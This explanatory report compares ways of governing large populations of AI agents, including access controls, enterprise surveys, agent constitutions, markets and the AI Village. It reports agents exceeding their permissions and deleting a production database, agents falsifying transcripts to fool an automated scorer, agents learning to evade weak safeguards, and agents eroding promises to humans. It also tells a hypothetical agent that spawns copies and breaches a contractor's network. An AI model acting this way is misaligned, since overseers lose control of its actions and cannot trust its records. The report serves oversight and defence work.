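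In late 2024, routine sewage sampling in Poland found poliovirus that matched samples from Spain, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom. Officials could respond without first identifying an infected person. *Detection of vaccine-derived poliovirus type 2 from sewage samples* (Wieczorek, Gad and colleagues, 2025) describes how they sampled more often and searched harder for cases of paralysis.

Surveillance can give very early warning of an outbreak. *Retrospective Analysis of Wild-Type Measles Virus in Wastewater During a Measles Outbreak* found measles virus in Oregon wastewater collected ten weeks before the first reported case in 2024. However, scientists discovered this only in a later study, too late to warn anyone. They did not sequence the virus, so they could not confirm that all of it came from the outbreak. Officials identified eight more cases after the last positive sample,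 so a negative sample did not mean measles had gone.

Sewage testing sometimes gives no early warning. In *Wastewater Respiratory Virus Surveillance in Remote Community, Alaska, USA, 2022–2024*, sewage tests for the virus that causes COVID-19 had a sensitivity of about 96% against weekly clinical results, but one peak in the sewage came eight days after the peak in patients. The evidence on influenza is also mixed. *Methodic aspects of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus detection in raw wastewater* cites some studies that found a lead of around ten days and one in which sewage lagged ordinary surveillance by about a week. Sewage results can also be hard to interpret. *A One-Year Wastewater-Based Surveillance Study of the Main Human Respiratory Viruses* describes two rises in a Spanish city's sewage in 2021 that never appeared in clinical data. Clinics may have missed infections, or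 the rises may have meant little.

Prisons are a closer match for the retailer than an open city is. *Using wastewater surveillance to improve infectious disease control in correctional facilities* argues that the absence of a virus is informative in a closed institution, because new infections usually arrive from outside. Clean samples become the norm, and one positive sample is a reason to act. In the same way, the retailer could monitor for behaviour that should never occur, and it could track trends in behaviour that always occurs at some low rate, such as early closures.

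### Lessons from antibiotic resistance

Bacteria adapt to whatever people use against them, and Chassang expects agents to do the same. Bacteria can pass genes to unrelated neighbours as well as to their descendants, on small rings of DNA called plasmids. Strategies can spread similarly between agents, even ones with no common origin, through text, code and files.

Weak defences can be worse than they look. A dose of antibiotic too small to stop ordinary bacteria still favours the resistant ones. Chassang argues that an agent that repeatedly meets a weak safeguard, without anyone containing it, can similarly learn how to get round it and pass on the method. A gateway that refused a bad request and then allowed a hundred more attempts would help the agent learn this. The retailer should suspend the agent after a few refusals, then find any files it wrote and block other agents from reading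 them. Chassang adds that laboratories that experiment on agents under weak security put everybody else at risk, since the agents that emerge may be better at evading controls.

Some experiments push agents to find ways past safeguards, much as medical researchers expose bacteria to antibiotics to see how resistance develops. Chassang thinks these experiments should face oversight in proportion to the capabilities they might create, with registration, containment and incident reports for the riskiest. The other proposal is that AI companies could keep some of their most capable models for monitoring and intervention, so that working agents have no chance to adapt to them. The World Health Organization similarly classes some antibiotics as "reserve" drugs, for use when others fail. A retailer that rents its models can't keep models in reserve alone, but it could at least keep its working agents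 away from the model that reviews them.

As Chassang acknowledges, the analogy has a limit, because bacteria become resistant through mutation and selection, while agents can plan ahead. An agent that knows which logs the reviewers read can act elsewhere or alter what they see. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. All the falsified records that the investigators noticed were small tests meant to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. So the retailer would need to keep its logs where agents cannot change them, and to choose its sentinel agents at random without telling them.

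## The rival view that agents are staff or software

The retailer wrote the instructions for its agents, including the cardboard agent, and can rewrite them. It can also log whatever the agents send, and an engineer can stop any of them with one command. A mayor who wants fewer burglaries has no such powers over burglars. Cities need police and licences because officials govern strangers who have rights and minds of their own. On this view, if the retailer has to look for suspects among its own agents, somebody made an engineering mistake earlier, and the retailer should correct that mistake instead of setting up a police force.

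The main official guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), takes this view. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advises organizations to secure agents within the frameworks they already use for computers. It also advises using agents only for low-risk tasks, which would probably keep the cardboard agent away from payments.

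NIST, the American standards agency, starts from a similar premise. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project was limited to agents inside organizations, where people have more control over the agents and can see more of what they do. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), an advance notice of a conference talk, reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses and describes it as a planned project.

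### One agent from creation to deletion

In the software version of this view, every agent has an identity, an owner, a log and a retirement date. It gets only the access its work requires, a rule called "least privilege", and its credentials soon expire. Documents from Microsoft and OpenAI show how this could work for the cardboard agent.

An engineer creates the agent from a blueprint, Microsoft's term for a template that defines a type of agent and what it may do. The agent inherits limited permissions from the blueprint, and Microsoft says the agent, its owner or its sponsor can request more. The owner is the engineer who maintains the agent's settings, and the sponsor is the buyer, who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it.

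The buyer then asks for 5,000 boxes. In the design in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), this request creates a token, a small piece of data that ties the task to the buyer and the running agent and states what the task permits. The agent exchanges the token for narrower credentials. One might let it read the supplier list for ten minutes, and another might let it place a single order. A thief who copied the first credential couldn't buy anything with it and could read the list only until the ten minutes ran out.

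The payment gateway checks each order against the task as well as the spending limit. In OpenAI's example, an agent processing invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier may be approved and the price within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. An employee would recognize a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because no rule covered renewals. An agent may go ahead, so the gateway has to hold the payment until a person approves it.

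If the agent misbehaves, the engineers have to stop it and also cancel its credentials. Stopping the agent may not cancel a credential that another service already holds, and cancelling the credential doesn't stop work already under way. If the buyer leaves the company, an automated workflow updates the sponsor or deactivates the agent. When the retailer eventually deletes the agent's identity, Microsoft's system cleans up the records that depended on it.

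Least privilege is the hardest part of this to get right. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set it when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable", and leave the question open. An agent with too little access will keep asking for more. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, two of the same researchers warn that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. If each of the retailer's 100,000 purchasing agents asked for approval once a day and each answer took 20 seconds, it would take about 70 people working full time to answer them.

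### Agents as employees

The staff version gives the cardboard agent a manager, a job description and regular reviews. FedEx has endorsed the general idea. *Jensen Huang on why 'agentic' will rewire a $50 trillion economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, quotes the company's digital chief, Vishal Talwar, as saying in May 2026 that FedEx treats agents as a "digital workforce" and governs them with "the same rigor and policies as our human teams". Huang made much the same claim at the event, a conference held by ServiceNow, which sells software for governing agents, is a Fortune partner and supplied materials for the article. Talwar stressed clear workflows, sound data and a layer of governance, but the article has no figures on how FedEx's agents behave.

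A job description can cover cases that no access rule lists. If the cardboard agent's job is "buying packaging for the stores", a document-signing contract is clearly outside that job. A manager can also notice when the work is no longer worth doing. Microsoft has built part of this into Entra, its identity system. According to the documentation, each agent can have a manager in the company hierarchy, as well as an owner and a sponsor, and the manager can request access for the agent.

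The comparison with employees weakens as the number of agents grows. If a manager can supervise ten agents, the retailer would need 10,000 managers for its purchasing agents. Some failures also happen too quickly for reviews to prevent them. ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, told the conference about an agent that gained extra permissions and deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds.

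Security specialists advise against the most literal form of the staff version, in which an agent logs in with an employee's account. OpenAI warns companies not to treat agents' identities as workforce identities. NIST points out that an agent with a user's account can impersonate that user, which makes it hard to prove later who did what. The staff version is therefore most useful for deciding which person answers for an agent. The retailer would still need the software version to control what the agent can access.

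### Microsoft's registry of its own agents

Microsoft is a good test of the software version because it both sells the tools and uses them. It counted more than 100,000 agents in its own systems when it announced Agent 365 in November 2025, about six months before releasing it. By the time VentureBeat published *Microsoft says ungoverned AI agents could become corporate double agents* in 2026, the number had passed 500,000.

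Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) describes what the registry records about each agent, including its owner, the platform it was built on, its intended users and whether it is still in service. Administrators can also use the registry to find agents that are unused, duplicated or without an owner. They can block an agent, delete it or assign it to someone else. When an employee leaves, Microsoft deletes their personal agents. It keeps agents that belong to a team, but the team must keep confirming that it is responsible for them.

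Reviewing hundreds of thousands of agents by hand is impractical, so administrators use scripts and automated rules to find the ones whose permissions, connections or usage need attention. They also watch for agents that suddenly become popular, which may be useful or a growing risk. One agent, Cowork, became the company's most widely used within weeks. Getting the IT, security, identity, product and business teams to look at the same facts every week was harder than the technology, which Garima Tiwari, a product manager on the project, had expected to be the hardest part.

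Microsoft's tools for managing agents still have gaps. According to its documentation, one of the main activity logs lists an agent's requests as those of an application or a user, so administrators have to check the sign-in records to tell which entries came from agents. The registry also began with agents on Microsoft's platforms, and Microsoft (2026) did not announce a preview of a feature for adding agents from Amazon's and Google's platforms until May.

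Microsoft insists that every agent have a human sponsor, but it also compares agents to "a school of fish" that nobody could tend one by one. Its administrators now do some of what a health department does, such as sorting a population by risk and looking for sudden changes. They came to these methods through ordinary IT management, which supports the civic view's claim that nobody can supervise so many agents individually, but doesn't show that a company needs anything like a court.

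### Surveys of agents that exceed their scope

The best-known figure on how companies are coping comes from a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the results in September. EMA questioned 202 IT and security leaders. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, they all worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Cequence, which sells security for agents, sponsored the survey.

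The 65% is the share of organizations that reported an agent acting "outside its intended scope or authorized access", in the wording TechInformed gives. It includes 29% that reported a measurable impact and 36% that reported a near miss. Just over a third knew of no such action.

The figure counts organizations, so it doesn't measure how often each agent misbehaves. A company where an agent opened the wrong folder once counts the same as a company where agents do it hourly. With 202 respondents, chance could move the figure by about seven points either way. It may also be too low, because leaders can't report incidents nobody noticed, and 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents.

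The other answers matter more for the rival view:

| Practice | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| At least somewhat confident that agents have no more access than they need | 94% |
| Give agents least privilege | 33% |
| Check an agent's authorization when it acts | 34% |
| Require and enforce a unique identity for every agent | 55% |
| Can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes | 32% |
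| Cannot easily produce a full record of one agent's last 30 days | 46% |

Organizations had also paused or ended about 30% of their pilots, and many of the agents in them kept their credentials. Defenders of treating agents as software can fairly reply that most of these organizations have not tried it yet. But these were large employers with security departments, and they fell this far short when many had only dozens of agents in production.

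Other surveys found similar gaps. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their permissions, and 54% reported having between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. Only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Zenity, another security company, sponsored the survey, according to BriefGlance's *AI Agent Security Lags, 53% of Firms Report Scope Violations*. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that in another of the alliance's surveys, only 11% automatically blocked agents that exceeded their scope. Security companies benefit from alarming results, so the exact percentages are less trustworthy than the pattern.

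### Owning without knowing

The retailer can own an agent without knowing it exists. A store manager can build one in an afternoon on a platform the IT department doesn't monitor. NIST notes that an agent running on an employee's own computer is hard to include in a central registry.

Agents can also create other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concede that agents may start helpers, or pass work along chains, in ways operators cannot always see. If the cardboard agent started five helpers and each new helper started five more, six rounds would produce almost 20,000 helpers. The retailer would own all of them, but its registry might still list only the original agent.

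The agencies sensibly propose refusing access to any agent or key missing from the registry and recording every delegation with an expiry time. The first gateway would then stop an unregistered helper. But if the helper borrowed the cardboard agent's credentials, the gateway would treat it as registered and let it through. In the EMA survey, 32% of organizations required unique identities but did not consistently enforce the rule, and another 3% let agents share or inherit credentials.

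Even complete logs can be misleading. The agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because a trusted agent took every action. In a real case in July, OpenAI did not control the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though it owned them and had records of their messages.

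The two sides are closer in the practical measures they support than in their arguments. The joint guidance recommends separate enclaves for risky agents, a registry, phased increases in autonomy, trust scores that fall after odd behaviour, and alerts when activity departs from its usual pattern. An advocate of civic institutions would recognize most of these as zoning, licensing, sanctions and surveillance. The two sides still disagree about whether a company also needs people who study the agent population as a whole, and investigators and judges who are independent of the agents' owners.

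### Checks on those who govern

Ownership gives the retailer more power over its agents than a city has over its residents. City governments also work under restraints that mostly don't apply to companies.

Residents can vote out the council that wrote the zoning code. The retailer doesn't need its agents' consent, but the customers and suppliers those agents deal with have no such vote. A customer with a broken kettle can at least shop elsewhere, but a small supplier that sells most of its boxes to the retailer may have to accept whatever the agents decide.

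A city cannot punish a suspect without a charge, a chance to answer it and a decision by someone other than the accuser. The retailer can delete an agent on suspicion, and this speed is one advantage of ownership. But a mistake harms people, such as the buyer whose work stops or a supplier that an agent has wrongly marked as fraudulent. Those people need a way to contest the decision, even if the agent doesn't.

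Cities also divide power between the council that makes the rules, the police who enforce them and the courts that judge cases. At the retailer, the head of purchasing might write the agents' instructions, decide whether padded orders count as a breach and earn a bonus on the savings. The joint guidance recommends separating duties, but chiefly between agents, so that an agent that reads data does not also act on it. Microsoft is working to divide responsibility among AI administrators, identity administrators, and security and compliance teams. That should catch honest mistakes, but all three groups work for the same company, whose leaders can overrule them.

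Reporters, courts and outside auditors can examine what a city does. The closest equivalent in the agencies' guidance is a recommendation for regular third-party reviews of systems with powerful access. But a company would usually choose the reviewer and could keep the findings private. Regulators and courts also hold companies to account, though mostly after something has gone wrong.

A retailer that took on a city's powers without these restraints would resemble a company town, where one employer owned the houses, ran the shop and paid the police. The rival view has no remedy for this. Its defenders would say that none is needed as long as the agents harm only their owner. That condition holds when the agents leave the retailer with surplus boxes, but not when a customer never receives a refund.

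### Evidence that would decide between the views

Incident records would be the easiest evidence to check. For each case of harm, an investigator could check whether the agent had an owner, least privilege, expiring credentials and a usable log. If nearly every case involved a missing control, companies should finish the access management they have begun before borrowing anything from cities. If many of the agents had every control in place, as the cardboard agent may have when it padded its authorized orders, tighter access would not have prevented the harm.

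A first step would be to compare the third of EMA's respondents that enforced least privilege with the rest, but the result could mislead. An agent with very broad permissions can hardly exceed them, so companies that grant such permissions might report fewer breaches of authorized access than those that enforce least privilege.

Companies could also estimate how many types of agent their registries miss. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second, and the same method works for agents. Suppose the retailer's registry lists 900 types of agent, and a separate scan of network traffic finds 600, of which 450 are also in the registry. The registry contains three-quarters of what the scan found, so the true total is probably about 900 ÷ 0.75 = 1,200, which means the registry is missing about 300. This estimate assumes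 that the two searches are independent. If the agents missing from the registry are also harder for the scan to detect, the true total is higher. A company that repeatedly found almost none missing would have good grounds for saying that owning its agents had enabled it to know which ones it has.

The strongest evidence would come from a trial. The retailer could give its purchasing agents in 40 regions full software controls, then add two things in 20 of those regions, chosen at random: a team that tracks problems across the whole population, and an investigator who doesn't report to the purchasing department. After six months it could compare losses, the time taken to discover problems and the cost of running each system. If the additions cost more than the losses they prevented, the rival view would be right, at least for purchasing. The two groups would need separate notes and message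 channels, because otherwise a warning issued in one group could protect agents in the other and hide the difference.

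## The rival view that agents need their own constitutions, markets and norms

The retailer can rewrite its own agents, but not those its suppliers send to negotiate with them. If one supplier's agent lies about its stock and wins an order, the honest agents that bid against it lose, and no single owner can correct all the agents involved. Some researchers conclude that agents first need something more basic than a city's departments, such as a constitution, a market or a set of norms, which the agents may have to help make and enforce. A police force relies on lawmakers, courts and a population that mostly accepts the law, and agents from different companies share none of these.

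### How well-behaved agents lose out

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine 100 fishing boats leaving harbour. After a radio warning about whales, 90 turn back. The other 10 carry on and return with full holds, so fewer boats are likely to turn back next time. Bariach and Law fear that agents will meet in a "digital state of nature", a version of Thomas Hobbes's idea of life without a common power to enforce rules. Even a well-intentioned agent would know little about how others will act, and it could lose business to agents that behave worse. Hobbes's remedy was to establish a sovereign rather than to improve people. Bariach and Law still want companies to train safe agents, but they want equal investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents meet.

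The retailer is already sovereign over its own agents, so the argument applies mainly to their dealings with outsiders. But the retailer could accidentally recreate the situation in the harbour if it gave more work each month to the purchasing agents with the lowest costs, because this would favour any that had learned to cheat suppliers.

### Rules about making rules

Anthropic uses "constitution" for written principles that shape a model in training. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) uses the word for rules that bind every agent in a shared setting, no matter who built the agent, and that govern how the agents may change lesser rules. The constitutional rules are harder to amend than the lesser ones, and something other than the agents enforces them.

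Ghoroghi writes about buildings, where agents for tenants and landlords might negotiate over heating, but the test for what belongs in a constitution applies more widely. A rule belongs there if letting the parties present change it could, at worst, do more harm than making it hard to change. The people harmed are often absent. The retailer's agents could safely revise the format of an order among themselves, but not the rule that customers get the refunds they are owed, because no customer is present when the agents decide. Ghoroghi's paper is a research agenda and reports no tests.

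*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a more detailed constitution that separates three powers. Agents make the working rules, ordinary software carries them out, and people judge disputes. Suppose the retailer, its suppliers and several freight companies use the design to share deliveries. People first write the basic rules and the voting procedure, which no agent can alter. An agent may then propose a way to divide the work if it finds five sponsors. A clerk agent publishes data on past performance, and the agents take a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds. The agents then rank all the proposals, and at least 60% of agents must take part. The winner is the proposal that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons.

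Software rejects the winner if it breaks the basic rules, for example by exceeding the budget. Otherwise a second clerk agent turns the winner into a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that carries out its own terms. People can read the contract even if they can't follow the agents' reasoning.

Agents then bid for the work. By default, quality counts for 60% of a bid's score and price for 40%. Quality is the agent's reputation multiplied by how well its skills match the job, and price is the fraction of the budget the bid would save. Suppose a delivery job has a budget of $3,000. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 and a match of 0.9 bids $2,400, and scores 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.51. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5. With the same match and a bid of $1,500, it scores 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.47, so the established agent wins even though it charges 60% more.

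Every agent must be traceable to a human owner, who pays a deposit and can lose it if the agent misbehaves. A panel of at least five people can freeze agents, order penalties and amend the constitution. Ruan and Zhang argue that if each owner keeps their own agent in line, the whole population will serve people reasonably well. They assume that most owners act in good faith and that the clerk agents are trustworthy. The argument is also weaker inside the retailer, where one company owns every agent and would be penalizing itself.

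The evidence for the design is thin. When Ruan and Zhang published in April, they had completed only pilots with five agents and mock contracts. Their main experiment, with 200 agents over 200 rounds, was still in progress. They estimate that the default settings would bring in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so people would have to adjust the settings to keep the system solvent. Ruan and Zhang also have an interest in the model's success, because both work for the NetX Foundation and an earlier paper on the model, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), builds it around NetX's contracts.

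### Four things a society has to do

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's argument that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. In the delivery scheme, somebody would have to pay for computing, decide whether speed matters more than cost, settle disputes over lorries, and make sure the refund rule still applies when a company replaces its model.

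The design puts values at the top, where they limit the shared norms. Those norms limit political decisions, which limit what agents may buy and sell. Ruan compares this to a thermostat, which uses almost no energy but controls a furnace that uses a lot. Each of the four functions divides into four institutions, and each institution into four parts, which gives a checklist of 64 items.

Ruan applied the checklist to OpenClaw, software for agents that people and organizations run independently and that find one another online. At most 19% of the items were present, and none of the expected links between the four functions worked. Ruan relied on public documents, and nobody has built the full design. The assessment also can't show that adding the missing institutions would reduce harm, because the checklist assumes that a society needs them. Ruan concedes that hostile agents would try to get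 around the institutions, and considers existing frameworks broadly adequate for systems that one company designs and runs. Most of the retailer's agents fit that description, so the software view still applies to them.

### Markets between agents

Tomašev and colleagues would let agents settle many conflicts by bidding. Suppose two store managers' agents both want the only lorry on Friday morning. The retailer gives each agent 100 credits a week. One bids 40 because its store's shelves are empty, and the other bids 25 because it wants to save credits for Monday. The bids reflect how much each manager needs the lorry, so nobody has to compare the two stores.

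The idea of equal budgets comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed testing such an auction for envy. The auction passes if no participant would swap what they won, plus their unspent credits, for what somebody else has. Equal budgets don't guarantee a fair contest, however, because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same lorry, and anyone without an agent can't bid.

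A market also needs a way to reward agents that contribute indirectly. If the cardboard agent gets a good price because a second agent found a supplier and a third checked its record, Tomašev and colleagues would have the market pass some of the credit back to both. Useful agents would earn more and build a reputation, which should encourage them to specialize. Working out what each agent contributed is hard, since agents would have good reason to exaggerate.

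Tomašev and colleagues only propose these markets, but researchers at Harvard have built and tested a related one. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that bid to act, gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually take on specialized roles. The researchers tried the system on tasks in mathematics, finance and chip design, and think it supports the idea that better rules can make a group of agents more capable, which is a separate question from whether such rules keep agents honest.

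### The farming game

Chassang asks what would happen if people lost control altogether and agents had to keep one another in line. In the model, AI agents run farms that grow either barley or hops. Each round, every barley farm meets a random hops farm, and they can make beer only if both agree to trade. Each farm then sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die, and the survivors take over the vacant land in proportion to what they invested. Each new farm inherits its parent's constitution, a short list of principles.

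Simple altruism fails because it slows a farm's growth. Suppose 90 farms send half their beer to humans and ten selfish farms send none. The selfish farms invest 10 barrels for every 45 that the altruists invest, so they win 18% of the vacant land although they make up 10% of the farms. Their share keeps growing in later rounds.

Altruists could refuse to trade with selfish farms, but a farm that stops refusing loses nothing and may make more trades. As such lenient farms spread, selfish ones find partners again. A further rule against trading with lenient farms has the same weakness, because no one punishes farms that ignore it. Chassang proves that any finite series of such rules can fail in this way.

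Strict norm enforcers avoid this with a rule that refers to itself, which is to refuse any partner that lacks a rule like this one. In a very large population, a few selfish newcomers then can't spread, because they can trade only with one another. But this protection has a limit. If selfish farms make up a fraction u of the population and enforcers share half their beer, the average investment per farm is:

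- selfish farm: u
- strict enforcer: ½ × (1 − u)

Selfish farms and strict enforcers grow equally fast when u is one-third. Above that, selfish farms grow faster, so strict enforcers need a two-thirds majority to be safe. Enforcers do badly as a minority because they give away half their beer and also refuse most possible partners.

In a finite population where principles occasionally change at random, a run of bad luck will eventually push the enforcers below two-thirds. Luck could also bring them back, but that takes a larger shift. If changes are rare and equally likely in both directions, the chance of finding only enforcers divided by the chance of finding only selfish farms is (1 − s)^(N − 1), where s is the share enforcers give away and N is the number of farms. With ten farms and s at one-half, a population would spend 512 times as long with only selfish farms as with only enforcers.

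Chassang's alternative is a pragmatic enforcer, which shares its beer and excludes others only when enough farms do the same. When it is outnumbered, it trades with everyone and keeps its beer, so it survives until conditions improve. With suitable thresholds, a population of pragmatic and selfish farms is entirely pragmatic at least half the time in the long run.

### A hundred farms run by a language model

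Chassang then tested these ideas on 100 farms, with OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna making every decision. Each set of starting principles had ten runs of 100 rounds. After every round, the agents revised their principles, and the model had a 25% chance of rewriting one of each farm's principles from scratch.

The pragmatic farms in this test were more generous than those in the theory. They sent humans 50% of their beer if their partner also promised to share, and 30% otherwise. They relaxed their trading rules when the average share sent to humans fell below 40%. The table gives the results over whole runs.

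| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Units sent to humans | Units produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism alone | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruism, refusing selfish partners | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Strict norm enforcement | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Strict enforcement gave humans a larger share of a smaller total, so they got hardly more beer than when farms refused selfish partners. Pragmatic enforcement gave them about 25% more beer than strict enforcement, but the difference is only borderline significant with ten runs each. The four sets of principles ranked in the same order with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

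Sharing declined under every rule. In the last 20 rounds, the first three groups sent humans only about 6% of their beer. The pragmatic group shared more than the others throughout, but its sharing also declined. As farms revised their principles, they weakened their promises to humans, added conditions, or replaced the promises with notes about which seeds grew best. Few became openly selfish. Refusals to trade lasted longer than generosity, so late in the runs humans still bore the burden of enforcement and got little in return.

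The results also depend on farms seeing each other's principles before they trade. The retailer could arrange this among its own agents, but a supplier might not reveal its instructions. Even if it did, outsiders could not easily check that its agent followed them in each decision. Chassang suggests that agents could judge one another by past conduct instead. Agents would also need to depend on one another, because a supplier that makes everything itself has little to fear from a refusal to trade.

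Pragmatism would be hard to defend to customers, since the refund for a broken kettle would depend on how other companies' agents behave. The retailer can also keep the refund rule in a file that its agents can't edit and stop any agent that ignores it, a simpler remedy that the model rules out. Much of the decline came from agents rewriting their own principles, which supports putting rules that protect outsiders in a constitution that agents can't change.

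### The AI Village

Few people have watched agents share a setting for long. One of the best-known attempts is the AI Village, which the research initiative AI Digest started with four agents working two hours a day. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes a later stage, with 27 agents working eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and a memory file, and they talk by group chat and email. They spend one to three weeks on each goal, such as setting up online shops or reducing global poverty.

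Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, found that the agents have trouble keeping a shared history. After every 40 actions, an agent chooses what to add to its memory file and shortens the file if it is too long. A guess can lose its "perhaps" in the process, and other agents then build on it as fact. The agents also write guides for newcomers without pointing newcomers to them, and rediscover lessons they have already recorded. Agents could similarly fail to read a constitution they are supposed to look up, which is a reason to have software enforce the important parts.

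New agents do pick up habits from their group. According to AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised*, Kimi K2.6, a model that joined near the end of a fundraising drive, seemed to copy the group's worst habits. It flooded message boards and then waited.

The Village can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and show that they occur outside short experiments. It can't establish their causes, because the models, goals, hours and number of agents have all changed over time, and there is no second village for comparison. The organizers warn that it doesn't isolate differences as a laboratory experiment would. Some of the problems may also be temporary. The AI Village blog reports that OpenAI's o3 often abandoned its goals and invented resources such as a budget, while the later GPT-5.2 did neither.

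A separate project with a similar name, the Agent Village, gave personal agents to residents of a temporary community in California in June 2026. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *239个AI Agent在加州社区实验四周并形成自组织社交与章程* (2026), reports that the 239 agents drafted a charter for themselves within four weeks. Language models write charters easily, so the draft is little evidence of whether agents would obey one when it went against their interests.

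Experiments on norms give some reason to think they might. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer could use a group's shared reasoning only if it followed the group's norm. Newcomers that followed the norm better gained access and answered more accurately. Denying access in this way is a milder version of Chassang's refusal to trade. But *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) warns that agents may converge because they imitate each other, without expecting anything of each other, and the habit could disappear when circumstances change. Experimenters also usually tell agents what they stand to gain. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that a purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" while being helpful to the supplier's agent isn't given explicit payoffs, so its norms may depend on its training.

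### Who makes the rules

The municipal model and its rivals differ most over what agents themselves should do.

| Approach | Who writes the everyday rules | Who enforces them | Who has the final word |
|---|---|---|---|
| City institutions | The company's staff | Staff and software | The company |
| AgentCity | Agents, by vote | Software | A panel of people |
| Agent markets | People set up the auction, and agents' bids set prices | The market, partly through reputation | People |
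| Chassang's farms | Agents revise inherited principles | Agents, by refusing to trade | No one |

The two views differ least on enforcement. A company can have agents report misconduct without giving them any say in its rules, and the Cournot experiment enforced rules that people had written. AgentCity lets agents write rules too, but people still control the constitution and the procedure. Only Chassang's model has no human control, and in its simulation people's share kept shrinking. It is better read as a study of what might slow the damage after people lose control than as a plan for a company that still has control.

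The best argument for letting agents write rules comes from research on people. In experiments on sharing a common resource, led by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, groups that could not communicate got 37% of the possible benefit, while groups that could talk repeatedly and set their own penalties got 97% to 100%. Ruan and Zhang add that people obey rules they chose more readily than identical rules imposed on them. However, one study they cite for this, Abatayo and Lynham (2016), found no such difference when the rules were the same. A difference appeared only when the groups that chose their rules could also talk to each other.

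### A test of self-government

AgentCity's main experiment measures compliance by comparing agents under smart contracts with agents under written instructions. Any difference could come from stronger enforcement, so the experiment will not settle whether agents should write their own rules.

A better test would use pairs of groups. In the first group of each pair, agents from several companies would propose and vote on rules for sharing lorries and paying refunds. Researchers would then impose the same rules on the second group, with the same enforcement and freedom to talk. If the first group obeyed more often, taking part in making the rules would have practical value. If not, the retailer could write the rules itself without reducing compliance. An inexpensive first version could reuse much of the setup in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*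 (2025), which simulates a fishing village where agents vote on a shared policy and choose whom to punish.

The researchers should add cheating agents to both groups to see whether the well-behaved ones lose out, as Bariach and Law predict. They should also ask agents privately what they expect others to do, then tell some of them that the others have stopped obeying. If those agents carry on exactly as before, shared expectations probably weren't keeping order.

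Testing whether people need the final say requires a separate comparison. In half the groups that write their own rules, human reviewers could veto any rule before it took effect, and the researchers would measure outcomes for both customers and companies. A veto is most valuable in rare cases, so a trial in which none occurred would not prove it unnecessary.

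## Whether rules for individuals work on agents that can be copied

A taxi driver who loses a licence for overcharging can't easily return under a new identity, because the driver has one body and one history and would need forged papers. Licences, criminal records and censuses all rely on people having one identity that is hard to change.

The cardboard agent has no such limits. An engineer can copy it along with its notes, so two agents have a record of placing the same order. The engineer can also split it, giving one part its supplier contacts and the other its spending authority, or merge its notes with those of another purchasing agent. A reset erases its notes, including any record of wrongdoing. If the retailer had suspended the cardboard agent the day before one of these changes, it would be hard to say which of the resulting agents the suspension applied to.

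### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. Somebody lets a Claude agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT, and sends out small Qwen agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

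The paper, by two law professors and a philosopher, separates two problems in this story. "Thin" identity ties each act to a human principal, so here it would show whose agent approved the connection. "Thick" identity sorts agents into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty can be applied to the unit that chose the act.

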